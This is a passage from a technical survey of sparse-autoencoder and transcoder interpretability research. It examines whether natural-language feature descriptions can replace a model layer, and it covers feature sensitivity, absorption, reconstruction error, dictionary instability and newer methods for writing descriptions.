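Paulo and Belrose also replaced only a fraction of the transcoder's features with simulated ones and kept the encoder's values for the rest. When they chose the features at random, using simulated values did more harm than setting them to zero. The calculation above predicts this if $c$ is below 0.5 for most features. The descriptions may still have contained true information about when the features fired, but the errors outweighed it.

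Without quantile normalization, the loss was much higher still. Features whose descriptions matched only loosely stayed active on a large share of tokens, with values unrelated to their usual range.

A random selection includes many badly described features, so the researchers also selected features by detection score. They found that higher fuzzing scores went with better predictions, as in Gemma. This suggests a compromise in which text replaces only the best-described features and the encoder computes the rest. Only part of the layer would then be readable, though that part might be reliable.

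That compromise would be of little use if the best-described features mattered least to the model, but evidence from SmolLM2 135M suggests that they don't. Quirke and colleagues grouped its transcoder features by fuzzing score, with about the same total number of activations in each group, and removed one group at a time. Nearly all the groups had the same effect on the loss. The exceptions were two groups with very high scores, which Quirke and colleagues interpreted as a positive link between interpretability and causal influence at the extremes.

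### Whether the text beats zero ablation

Paulo and Belrose describe the main result in more than one way. In the abstract on EleutherAI's page *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?*, they call the increase in loss "statistically similar" to that from replacing the transcoder's output with zeros (zero ablation). They add that more detailed descriptions are needed to get "substantially above" this baseline, which could be read as a small gain already. In an appendix, however, they predict that the text would do better than zero ablation if they had more passages, which implies that it had not clearly done so with 10,000. In their later paper on scoring without descriptions, they say the experiment had "mostly negative results".

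The prediction in the appendix is based on a problem with quantile normalization. The average feature fires about ten times in 10,000 passages and once in 1,000, and many features fire much less often. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 has about a one-in-ten chance of firing even once in the 10,000 test passages. The 10-million-token sample gives a good estimate of how often a feature fires in general, but its rate in the test passages can be very different. When the researchers used only 1,000 passages, the mismatch was larger and the results were much worse.

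They then matched the predictions to the true activation values on the test passages themselves, which improved the results significantly with both 1,000 and 10,000 passages. They expect the two versions to converge as the number of passages grows, and the text descriptions to then outperform zero ablation.

However, the improved version uses some information about the true activations: how many passages activate each feature and how strongly, though not which passages. If a feature never fires in the test set, normalization sets all its predictions to zero, so it can't produce false positives. With 1,000 passages, this would apply to about 38% of features if every feature fired at the average rate. In practice the rates are uneven, so the share is probably higher.

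This information becomes less useful as the number of passages grows. The two versions should converge, but this may be partly because the better version loses its advantage. The improvement between 1,000 and 10,000 passages is some evidence for the researchers' prediction, but it does not settle whether the two versions would meet above zero ablation.

The comparison may also favor the text version, which keeps the skip connection. If the zero-ablation baseline removed the layer's whole output, as the abstract suggests, it also removed the skip connection's contribution. A stricter baseline would set all 32,768 features to zero but keep the skip connection. The text version only tied with the weaker baseline, so it might well lose to the stricter one, which would mean the descriptions do more harm than good.

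### The cost of a larger test

Testing 32,768 features on 10,000 passages took about 327 million predictions. Paulo and Belrose would have liked to use 100,000 passages, which would take 3.3 billion.

Paulo and colleagues had earlier estimated that simulation with Llama 70B would cost $3,600 for 100,000 features on 100 passages each, or 10 million feature-passage pairs. At that rate, 327 million pairs would cost about $118,000. The actual experiment must have cost much less because it used an 8B model, but the cost still grows with the number of features times the number of tokens.

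Running the simulator on every token of a 64-token passage would take 2.1 million predictions for one layer and 25 million for all twelve. Llama 3 8B has about fifty times as many parameters as Pythia 160M, and it must be run separately for each feature. Even if each prediction took only as much computation as processing one token with Llama, the rewritten layer would need about 1.6 million times as much computation per token as the whole of Pythia. That is acceptable for testing whether the descriptions carry enough information, but too much for running a model in practice.

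### How far the result generalises

The experiment covers one layer of one small model. Rewriting all twelve layers would probably do worse, because the errors from each layer would add up in the residual stream. These errors would reach the next layer's simulator only indirectly, since its input is text rather than the model's vectors. A larger model might have features that are easier to describe, but size alone does not guarantee this. In the transcoder comparison, the fuzzing score for skip transcoders was 86.4% in Pythia 160M and 89.5% in Pythia 410M, which also had twice as many features. The scores for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B were slightly lower than for Pythia 160M.

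Paulo and Belrose blame the brevity of the descriptions, and a single sentence does leave out a lot. Quirke and colleagues show a feature described as responding to the verb "search" or its variants, and this description made no errors in the scoring tests. Yet the feature does not fire on a "Search" in a list of book titles among its own examples, and a simulator could not predict this from the description.

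The simulator was also weak, even for its time. Paulo and Belrose later reported that the closely related Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time in the intruder test, where guessing would give 20%. A model that can barely recognise a feature's pattern from marked examples may also struggle to apply a good description of it. We therefore can't attribute the failure on Pythia to the descriptions alone, although a much larger simulator had hardly improved recall on Gemma.

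## When the features themselves are at fault

Better descriptions or a stronger simulator might have improved the Pythia result, but they could not have corrected faults in the features themselves. A feature may fail to activate on text that looks just like the text that activates it. A dictionary may miss part of what the model represents, or divide it into features that another training run would not reproduce.

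### Testing a feature without describing it

EleutherAI found that sentences written from a feature's description often failed to activate the feature, but either the description or the feature could have been the cause. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using descriptions. They measured feature sensitivity, which is how often a feature fires on new text that resembles its known activating examples.

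The researchers collected 15 examples for each feature from 2 million tokens of text, ten with the strongest activations and five sampled with a preference for stronger ones. Each example included ten tokens on either side of the active one. GPT-4.1-mini read the 15 examples and wrote ten new texts of the same kind. For a feature whose examples all mention watermelons, the new texts might be about a watermelon-eating contest or a sorbet recipe. The researchers ran the new texts through the model and the SAE and measured the share that activated the feature. In early trials, they also gave GPT-4.1-mini an automatically generated description of the feature. The new texts then activated the feature less often, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

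The main test used Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, and analysed the 2,061 that passed two filters. Of these, 1,347 looked highly interpretable, scoring at least 0.9 on an automated test like those described earlier. But 82 of them, about 6%, had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they fired on no more than half of the matching texts, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Across all 2,061 features, the correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24.

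With ten texts per feature, some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A feature that fires on 60% of matching texts would score 0.5 or less about 37% of the time. It would score 0.2 or less only about 1% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the 23.

The new texts might also have been bad imitations. Human raters checked this by comparing 102 texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the 24 true examples. Only one of the failed texts seemed unrelated. The groups were small and at least some raters belonged to the research team, but the result supports the view that the features were at fault, not the texts.

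Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92 to 0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The same decline appeared in smaller SAEs of seven designs, including one intended to avoid the problems of large dictionaries.

The filters probably make these figures look better than they should. One removed features with fewer than 15 activations in the 2 million tokens. The other removed features that often stopped firing when the researchers cut the examples to short snippets. Together they excluded 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the filtering may favour common and simple features over ones that depend on a longer passage.

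For a text rewrite, low sensitivity mainly causes false positives. Suppose a description fits a feature's examples perfectly, and the simulator marks the feature as active on all text of that kind. If the feature fires on only 86% of such text, the simulator's precision is at most 86%, which means at least one false positive for about every six true positives. The Gemma 2 9B simulator produced far more false positives than that, so low sensitivity explains only a small part of its failure, at least if the features behave like those that passed the filters.

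### Exceptions that a description would have to list

One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies features that track a word's first letter. In one Gemma Scope SAE, feature 6510 seems to mean "starts with S". It fires on most such words but not on "short". Feature 1085 does fire on "short", and its decoder direction includes a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as feature 6510's. Because feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the vector.

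The researchers confirmed that the model was using this component. They asked the model for the first letter of "short" and zeroed features one at a time. Zeroing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

Training favours this arrangement because it uses fewer active features. Suppose $p$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ is the direction for everything else about the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The vector for "short" is then $p + c$. An SAE could represent it in two ways:

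$$1 \cdot p + 1 \cdot c \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both versions give the same vector. The one on the left needs two active features with a total activation of 2, while the one on the right needs one feature with an activation of about 1.41. Training an SAE with a penalty on total activation will therefore favor the version on the right. That version also helps a TopK SAE, because it leaves room for another active feature.

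Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with artificial data, in which a general feature was present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. In a version where the two occurred independently, the SAE recovered both correctly. When the specific feature occurred only with the general one, the SAE's general feature did not activate on inputs containing the specific one, so it missed a fifth of the cases it should have covered. They also found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested on real language models, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not get rid of it.

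An accurate description of feature 6510 would have to read "words that start with S, except 'short'", with any other absorbed words also listed as exceptions. Someone who writes descriptions from activating examples alone cannot find these exceptions, because the examples don't include words that fail to activate the feature. Describing feature 1085 as "the word 'short'" correctly identifies when it fires but omits that it also represents the first letter. A reader trying to follow how the model spells "short" would find no active feature whose description mentions the letter S.

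Splitting, in which one broad feature may become several narrower ones as a dictionary grows, is less serious. Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". They don't regard this as a problem in itself, since both features are easy to recognise and either level of detail may be useful. But each description now has to specify upper or lower case, because "words starting with L" would be wrong for both features. The Arabic-script feature described earlier had the same difficulty with the prefix "al-". The distinction is simple when there are only two features, but if there were dozens, each description would have to exclude many close neighbours.

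### Features that fall silent because others score higher

In a TopK SAE, a feature can also become inactive because enough other features score higher, even if its own score has not changed. A simulator can't predict this from a description of that feature alone. The Pythia transcoder also used TopK, so its simulator would have needed the scores of all the other features.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. They trained small TopK SAEs on GPT-2, with 3,072 to 12,288 features. When they raised the number of features and $k$ together, the features they class as common continued to fire on nearly all the paraphrases, while the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585. They then varied the two separately:

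| Setting | Sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|
| $k$ = 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
| 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 features | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

So the decline came from $k$, not from the size of the dictionary, probably because a larger $k$ admits features with low scores, many of them nearly tied, which a small change in wording can reorder. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Huang and colleagues partly remedied this by adding a training objective that keeps active features ranked above their closest competitors when the wording changes. This raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.8 percentage points on new texts and left reconstruction about the same.

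These results conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell with dictionary size and rose with the number of active features. The two studies measured different things. A paraphrase may remove the word that a feature responds to, in which case the feature should not fire, whereas GPT-4.1-mini could keep that word in its imitations. The Gemma Scope SAEs also give each feature its own threshold, so one feature firing doesn't prevent another from firing. Huang and colleagues also use "rare" in an unusual way, for features active on 0.5% to 5% of vectors. In the Gemma 2 9B SAE, with 49 active features per token, at most 9,800 of the 131,072 features could fire on 0.5% of tokens or more. The trend for features that fire less often than that is therefore still unclear.

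### Problems among the strongest features

A rewrite can work despite many bad features if the strongest ones are good, because these make up most of the vector. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* tested whether the strongest features are good, using more than 600 SAEs. It measured a feature's importance by its dominance, which is its average share of the total activation. For each sampled feature, a language model read the description and tried to rank three passages by how strongly they activated the feature. Random guessing would give the right order one time in six.

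The model succeeded 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small on average but varies by SAE design. It was about 6 points for BatchTopK SAEs, which choose the largest activations across a batch of tokens, and was absent from two of the seven designs. The test relies on descriptions, so it can't fully separate a bad feature from a badly described one, but the gap persisted when the researchers asked for longer descriptions. They also trained 210 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, which required no descriptions, and the dominant features were again more likely to fire on more than one concept.

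Dominant features also had more near-duplicates, 1.64 times as many as the average feature in the median SAE. Two features counted as near-duplicates if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Such pairs can arise when an SAE spreads one direction over several features that fire in different contexts, which *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* calls "sharding". In an SAE for Pythia 160M, for example, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, but they fired together on only 7 tokens, out of 316 activations for one and 57 for the other. Adding either direction to the model's vector raised the probability of the same target word in most prompts, and by similar amounts.

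Correct descriptions of these two features would be "the word 'the'" and "possessives". A reader would know when each fires but would have no reason to suspect they do nearly the same thing. A simulator that confused the two would make one of the milder near misses discussed earlier, but the redundancy does more harm to a reader who wants to know what the features do.

### What the dictionary leaves out

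Even a perfect simulator would inherit the SAE's reconstruction error, which for GPT-4 in 2024 was as costly as cutting its pretraining compute to 10%. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but slowly. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 SAEs, measured as a share of the variance of the activations. With $n$ features, $k$ of them active, it has the form

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

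The first term shrinks as $n$ grows, but the second does not depend on $n$. With the researchers' fitted values and $k = 32$, the formula gives an error of about 42% for 131,072 features and 30% for 16 million. The second term contributes 20 points in both cases. This suggests that part of the activation can't be decomposed this way, at least at practical sizes. The researchers thought some of this part might be unstructured noise or another kind of structure. They also found that larger language models need more features to reach the same error.

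Newer figures come mostly from small open models. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, report how much of the loss SAEs recover, compared with replacing the residual stream by zeros or by its average:

| Model | Features | Active per token | Recovered, against zeros | Recovered, against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 35 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
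| GPT-2 small | 12,288 | 44 | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| GPT-2 small | 98,304 | 44 | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 43 | 98.3% | 98.0% |

The last eightfold increase for GPT-2 removed only about a third of the remaining loss. These percentages also make the SAEs look better than they are, because zeroing the residual stream is an easy baseline to beat. If zeroing raises the loss by 8 nats, an SAE that recovers 98% of that still raises it by 0.16 nats. The GPT-4 SAE did about as well by this measure in 2024, so the newer figures are not evidence that SAEs have improved much since.

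An SAE can approximate the model more closely by using more features at once, but this makes its account harder to read. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports one SAE for Gemma 2 2B that recovers 99.5% of the loss. It uses an average of 1,290 active features per token to represent a vector of 2,304 numbers, so a reader would need more than a thousand descriptions for each token at a single layer.

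The damage also depends on the layer. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) inserted SAE reconstructions into GPT-2 small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B and derived an upper limit on each original model's loss. The limit is the sum of the loss with the SAE in place, the average change in loss that the SAE causes, and allowances for features missing from a calibration sample and for sampling error. In Llama, later layers gave tighter limits, because the SAEs reconstructed them better and fewer layers remained to amplify the error. This pattern was much weaker in GPT-2. They call a limit informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. All three models met this weak standard, but a model could meet it and still predict text far worse than the original. The test also does not measure whether anyone can understand the features, a question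 Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal explicitly leave aside.

### Several dictionaries for one model

If a model had one true set of features, researchers could write a complete and final dictionary of them. Leask and colleagues looked for such a set by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checking whether the reconstruction improved. Some features did improve it, so the smaller SAE had been missing some information. For example, the 1,536-feature SAE for GPT-2 has a feature for "make sure", but the closest features in the 768-feature SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On text that activates this feature, the smaller SAE's error rises by twice as much as the larger one's.

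Other features in the larger SAE combined features that the smaller one already had. The researchers use three colours and three shapes to explain why sparsity encourages this. Six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", can do it with only one active at a time. The larger dictionary is sparser but adds no information, and its features are less basic.

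To test whether real features are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given five options, GPT-4o-mini matched a feature to the descriptions of its parts 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the breakdown leaves out a lot.

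"Albert Einstein" and "a famous German scientist whose name starts with E" may both accurately describe the same activation. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic units, but they say SAEs may still be useful and advise choosing the size to suit the task. That advice seems adequate for regenerating activations from text, since any dictionary will do if it reconstructs the vector and its features are easy to describe. It is less satisfying for showing which steps the model takes, because the steps may look different in another dictionary.

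The choice of dictionary is also hard to check, because features can score well without being the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained SAEs with 3,200 features on them. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all among the most common. The fourth, the TopK SAE, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, it recovered 99.9%. OpenAI used the TopK design for GPT-4, and Paulo and Belrose used it for Pythia, so the worst results may not apply to those dictionaries. Real activations also differ from the artificial ones, whose features occurred independently.

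The researchers compared ordinary SAEs with partly random versions on real activations from Gemma 2 2B, where the true features are unknown. One version kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another kept its encoder fixed at random values. In a third, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. Descriptions of this third version's features scored 0.88 on a detection-style test, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE.

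That near-tie is less damaging than it sounds. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still reach about 0.6 with almost any target, far more than a random direction would reach in 2,304 dimensions. The version with a fixed random encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Holding the encoder or the decoder fixed also lowered the explained variance from 0.85 to about 0.6. The SAE with entirely random weights that Paulo and colleagues had tested scored barely above chance. The comparison does establish, though, that a high description score can't show that training found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They did not test transcoders.

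An SAE's features also change with the amount of training data. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as recovered if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same reference feature, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

| SAE for Gemma 2 2B | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
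|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so two SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well while most of their features differ. These percentages may also overstate how many features would match if the SAEs started from different random weights. In two of the three matched pairs the researchers show, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs, which suggests that the training runs started from the same weights.

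When features from two runs are only moderately similar, a description of one may not fit the other. In one such pair, the feature from the smaller run responds to medical topics such as cancer, while its counterpart responds to mathematical expressions and code. Only the pair with high similarity had nearly the same description for both features, "comparative adjectives and adverbs".

Paulo and Belrose had earlier found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn substantially different features. Ghosh and colleagues cite two replies. Lan and colleagues found that the features of different SAEs span similar spaces, even across language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that change between runs contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and fall into small groups that span the same space each time. The features in such a group are like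 the axes of a map, which can be rotated and still locate every place. If this is right, two text accounts of the same model would share most of the features that matter and differ mainly in how they divide up the rest. But the rest would need separate descriptions in each account, and a reader could not treat those individual features as parts of the model.

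## Attempts to write better descriptions

Paulo and Belrose concluded from the Pythia experiment that a rewrite needs more detailed descriptions. Researchers have since tried several new ways of writing them, in most cases because they thought existing descriptions were too broad.

### Testing and revising a description

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, show where a description is too broad by looking for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. For the earlier "don't stop" feature, this could be a sentence about a bus stop. They also build each description from separate components, which suits features with more than one meaning, and revise it through a tree of alternatives. They report that both changes improved the descriptions, and that the closely matched sentences exposed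 biases in existing methods. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, summarises the main bias they found as a bias towards recall in detection scoring, which favours broad descriptions.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) runs small experiments on each feature. GPT-5 reads ten passages from Neuronpedia that strongly activate the feature and proposes four descriptions. It writes a test text for each description, and a program runs the text through the model being studied and measures how strongly the feature fires. GPT-5 uses the result to accept, reject or rewrite the description, or to try another text. It then merges the accepted descriptions into one.

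For example, the single-pass description of one feature in a transcoder for Qwen3 4B covered English negative contractions that use "n't". In the tests, the feature did not fire on "won't" or "don't", and the revised description covers only the ending of "can't".

Han and colleagues compared the two kinds of description, both written by GPT-5, on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in each of Qwen3 4B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-OSS 20B. To measure generative accuracy, they had a language model write new sentences from each description alone and calculated the share that activated the feature to more than half of its highest value in the ten original passages. Averaged over the twelve layers, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59. The correlation between simulated and true activations rose much less, from 0.64 to 0.71.

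The correlation probably rose less because it is calculated on passages that contain few near misses. These passages come from the feature's own high, medium and low activation groups. OpenAI's scoring passages for GPT-2 also contain few near misses.

The experiments also take a lot of computation. Han and colleagues report about 26,500 tokens per turn, so even one turn per feature would take about 3.5 billion tokens for a dictionary of 131,072 features.

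### Training a model to write descriptions

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, use activations as a training signal. Their explainer is an instruction-tuned version of the model whose features it describes. It sees no example passages. Instead, the researchers add the feature's decoder direction $v$ to the explainer's own activation vector $h$ at a placeholder token in the prompt:

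$$h' = h + \frac{\|h\|}{\|v\|}\,v$$

The researchers first train the explainer to reproduce Neuronpedia's descriptions. The explainer then writes six descriptions of each new feature, and a second language model writes four texts from each description. The reward for a description is the feature's strongest activation on any of its four texts. The researchers then pair the best description with one that scored clearly lower and apply direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make the better of two answers more likely and the worse less likely. They do this twice.

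For one feature in Llama 3.1 8B, the description changed like this (shortened here):

| Stage | Description | Generative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | naval ships and their specifications | 0% |
| First round | shipbuilding and naval history, especially ship classes and their fates | 80% |
| Second round | shipbuilding and commissioning, especially in the Royal Navy, including cancelled ships | 100% |

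The next table gives the average generative accuracy on 300 unseen features per layer. GPT-4o-mini wrote Neuronpedia's default descriptions. The stronger models used to write descriptions are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Model and layer | Features | Neuronpedia default | Better of the two stronger writers | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 16,384 | 21.0% | 40.0% | 46.1% |
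| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 16,384 | 27.8% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 32,768 | 33.9% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 32,768 | 27.9% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 131,072 | 37.6% | 44.4% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 131,072 | 16.2% | 18.8% | 26.6% |

In the two smaller models, most of the improvement over the default also came from using a stronger model to write the descriptions. The training added another 3 to 6 points in those models, and 8 or 9 in Gemma 2 27B. He and colleagues report a statistically significant gain of 5.9 points over GPT-5 at layer 15 of Llama, but that test uses a GPT-5 score of 52.5%, while their main results give 54.5%. They report no such test against Claude, which was only 2.7 points behind.

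The reward doesn't penalize some flaws that matter for simulation. Because only the best of the four texts counts, "the word 'stop'" would get the same reward as "'stop' after 'don't'" if one text contained "don't stop". A description that names one trigger and omits three others isn't penalized either. The texts can also be unlike ordinary writing. For a feature that responds to "Hates" in film titles, the test text strung together three such titles and produced an activation of 12.4, over four times the highest value stored on Neuronpedia. He and colleagues count this as a success for the method. The result confirms the trigger but gives little information about the feature's usual, weaker activations.

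*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) injects decoder directions in much the same way but trains only by imitation. It retrains the layers above the injection point in Gemma 3 models to imitate up to 48,000 Neuronpedia descriptions that a language model has judged specific and well supported. The dictionaries have about 262,000 features. The score is the share of unseen features whose new description agrees with Neuronpedia's, according to a judge. The best 27B model scored 52% and 56% on two random samples of features whose descriptions had passed quality filters, and 81% on a smaller sample of low-numbered features. Without the training, it scored between 1% and 3%. The 1B model never scored above 36%.

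The main gain is that the trained model describes a feature from its direction alone, so nobody has to run a large body of text through the model first. It also worked on a second dictionary at the same layer without further training. But agreement with Neuronpedia can't show that the descriptions are better than Neuronpedia's, and Meng and colleagues warn that it doesn't establish correctness. Some descriptions do look better. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model describes it as "forever", the token that activates it most strongly in every example. Meng and colleagues did not compare their method with SAEExplainer because the two projects used different models and He and colleagues had not released theirs.

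### Describing what a feature does

These methods mostly describe the text that activates a feature. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, also describe what the feature does next, and they work from the weights alone, with no example text and no language model to write descriptions. For a feature with encoder vector $e$ and decoder direction $d$, they calculate two scores for every token in the vocabulary:

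$$\text{input score of token } t = e \cdot E_t \qquad\qquad \text{output score of token } t = \text{norm}(d) \cdot U_t$$

$E_t$ is the token's starting vector, and $U_t$ is the vector the model uses at the end to calculate the token's logit, which it converts into a probability. A high input score means the token itself tends to activate the feature, and a high output score means the feature makes the token more likely. For example, one feature at layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

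Liu and Deng count a feature as "semantic" if its ten top tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. By output score, an average of 24% of features pass in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. These shares depend on the thresholds, which they set at the median of one layer, but the pattern across layers hardly changes when the thresholds change. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features pass by output score in the early layers, and more than half do in the last. By input score, the share tends to fall in later layers.

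To check that the output scores reflect real effects, they switched off semantic features while the model ran and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. The change was larger than for a matched non-semantic feature in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched features.

A simulator could make only limited use of these token lists. The encoder reads the whole residual stream, so the input score is just one part of what activates a feature:

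$$e \cdot x = e \cdot E_t + e \cdot (\text{everything the layers have added so far})$$

In the first layers the second term may be small, but deeper in the model it can determine whether the feature fires. The output list describes what happens once the feature is active, so a simulator can't use it to predict when the feature will fire.

The output side is more useful for showing how features affect one another. Liu and Deng also calculate how a feature changes which tokens its own token attends to in each attention head of the next layer, and how strongly later tokens attend to it. In "Please don't stop", this could help explain why a head attends from "stop" to "Please". The transcoder method of Dunefsky and colleagues takes that attention pattern as given.

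A short description may not have room for both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. He and colleagues also tested whether their descriptions fitted the text a model wrote when they amplified the feature. When they let the explainer choose from ten candidate descriptions instead of two, generative accuracy rose, but performance on this output test fell. They argue that selecting for high activation favours narrow descriptions that lose some of the feature's broader meaning.

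A trained model can also predict a feature's effect on a particular text. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B was correct 64% of the time when describing how adding a feature would change its own output, up from 8% before training. But the model gives a separate answer for each text, so a reader could not look these answers up in a fixed list of descriptions.

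### Whether the false-positive rate would fall

The simulator's false-positive rate would have to fall roughly 500-fold, from about 10% to 0.02%, for true positives to outnumber false ones in the Gemma 2 9B dictionary. None of these methods comes with a measurement of this rate on ordinary text, where nearly every feature is inactive.

Ma and colleagues' near misses are a demanding test, but we can't convert a score on selected near misses into an overall rate without knowing how often such sentences occur. Han and colleagues take their test passages from each feature's activation groups. Meng and colleagues compare descriptions with other descriptions, and Liu and Deng don't use a simulator.

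He and colleagues used balanced samples of five texts that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. They also had people choose between a text that activates the feature and a similar one that doesn't. The neutral texts mainly reveal misses, where the feature fires on something its description doesn't cover. They are a weak test of specificity, because any sparse feature will usually be silent on unrelated text, even if its description is wrong. At layer 15 of Llama, the average activation on texts meant to leave the feature silent was 0.01 for SAEExplainer's descriptions and 0.02 for Neuronpedia's default ones.

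Generative accuracy comes closest to what a rewrite needs, because a feature that stays silent on text that fits its description causes a false positive. In the simplified calculation for Gemma, a rewrite helps only if more than half of the marked features are truly active. SAEExplainer's 54% at layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B would just pass, and its 27% at layer 22 would not. (The true shares may be higher, because activations below half of the maximum count as failures.)

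However, this assumes that the simulator marks a feature as active only when the text fits the description as clearly as a sentence written to match it. EleutherAI's simulator marked inactive features as active far too often for that, so many of its false positives must have come from looser matches. Narrower descriptions should reduce these. But even if they removed nine out of ten false positives, the false-positive rate would still be about fifty times too high.

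Researchers could estimate a simulator's average false-positive rate without testing a whole dictionary. If the simulator made no mistakes on 15,000 randomly chosen pairs of a token and a feature inactive on that token, they could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 0.02%.

Features that share a description also cause false positives. McCann examined 722 features in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that people had labelled by hand, and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. Many of these were in different layers, which is harmless in a rewrite of one layer. But ten features at a single place in one model all had the label "she". A simulator given the same label and passage will predict the same value for all ten. If it predicts that they fire on a particular "she" and only one does, the other nine predictions are false positives.

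SAEExplainer reduces one form of this problem, in which two features whose directions are far apart get similar descriptions. He et al. measured how often such pairs had descriptions whose similarity ranked in the top tenth of all pairs. The share was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's. However, a simulator is more likely to confuse features that fire on similar text. For those cases, McCann proposes a score that measures how well a judge can use one feature's description to tell passages that activate it from passages that activate only a close neighbour. A description that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. McCann has not yet tested the score on descriptions written by language models.

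No one appears to have published a repeat of the substitution test with any of these richer descriptions or with a much stronger simulator. The existing evidence on stronger simulators comes from 2024 models, which brought only small gains on Gemma. More recent work has mostly used stronger models to write descriptions and test sentences, which doesn't show how well they would pick out active features from a full dictionary. It is unknown whether either change would make the substitution beat zero ablation.

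### Length and readability

More precise descriptions can be hard to read. Han and colleagues list one for a feature in Qwen3 4B that fires on "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", which all contain the letters "mst", but not on the plural "hamstrings", on "hamster" or on other German cities ending in "-stadt". A simulator or a patient reader could apply this description, but the reader would still have little idea what the model uses the feature for.

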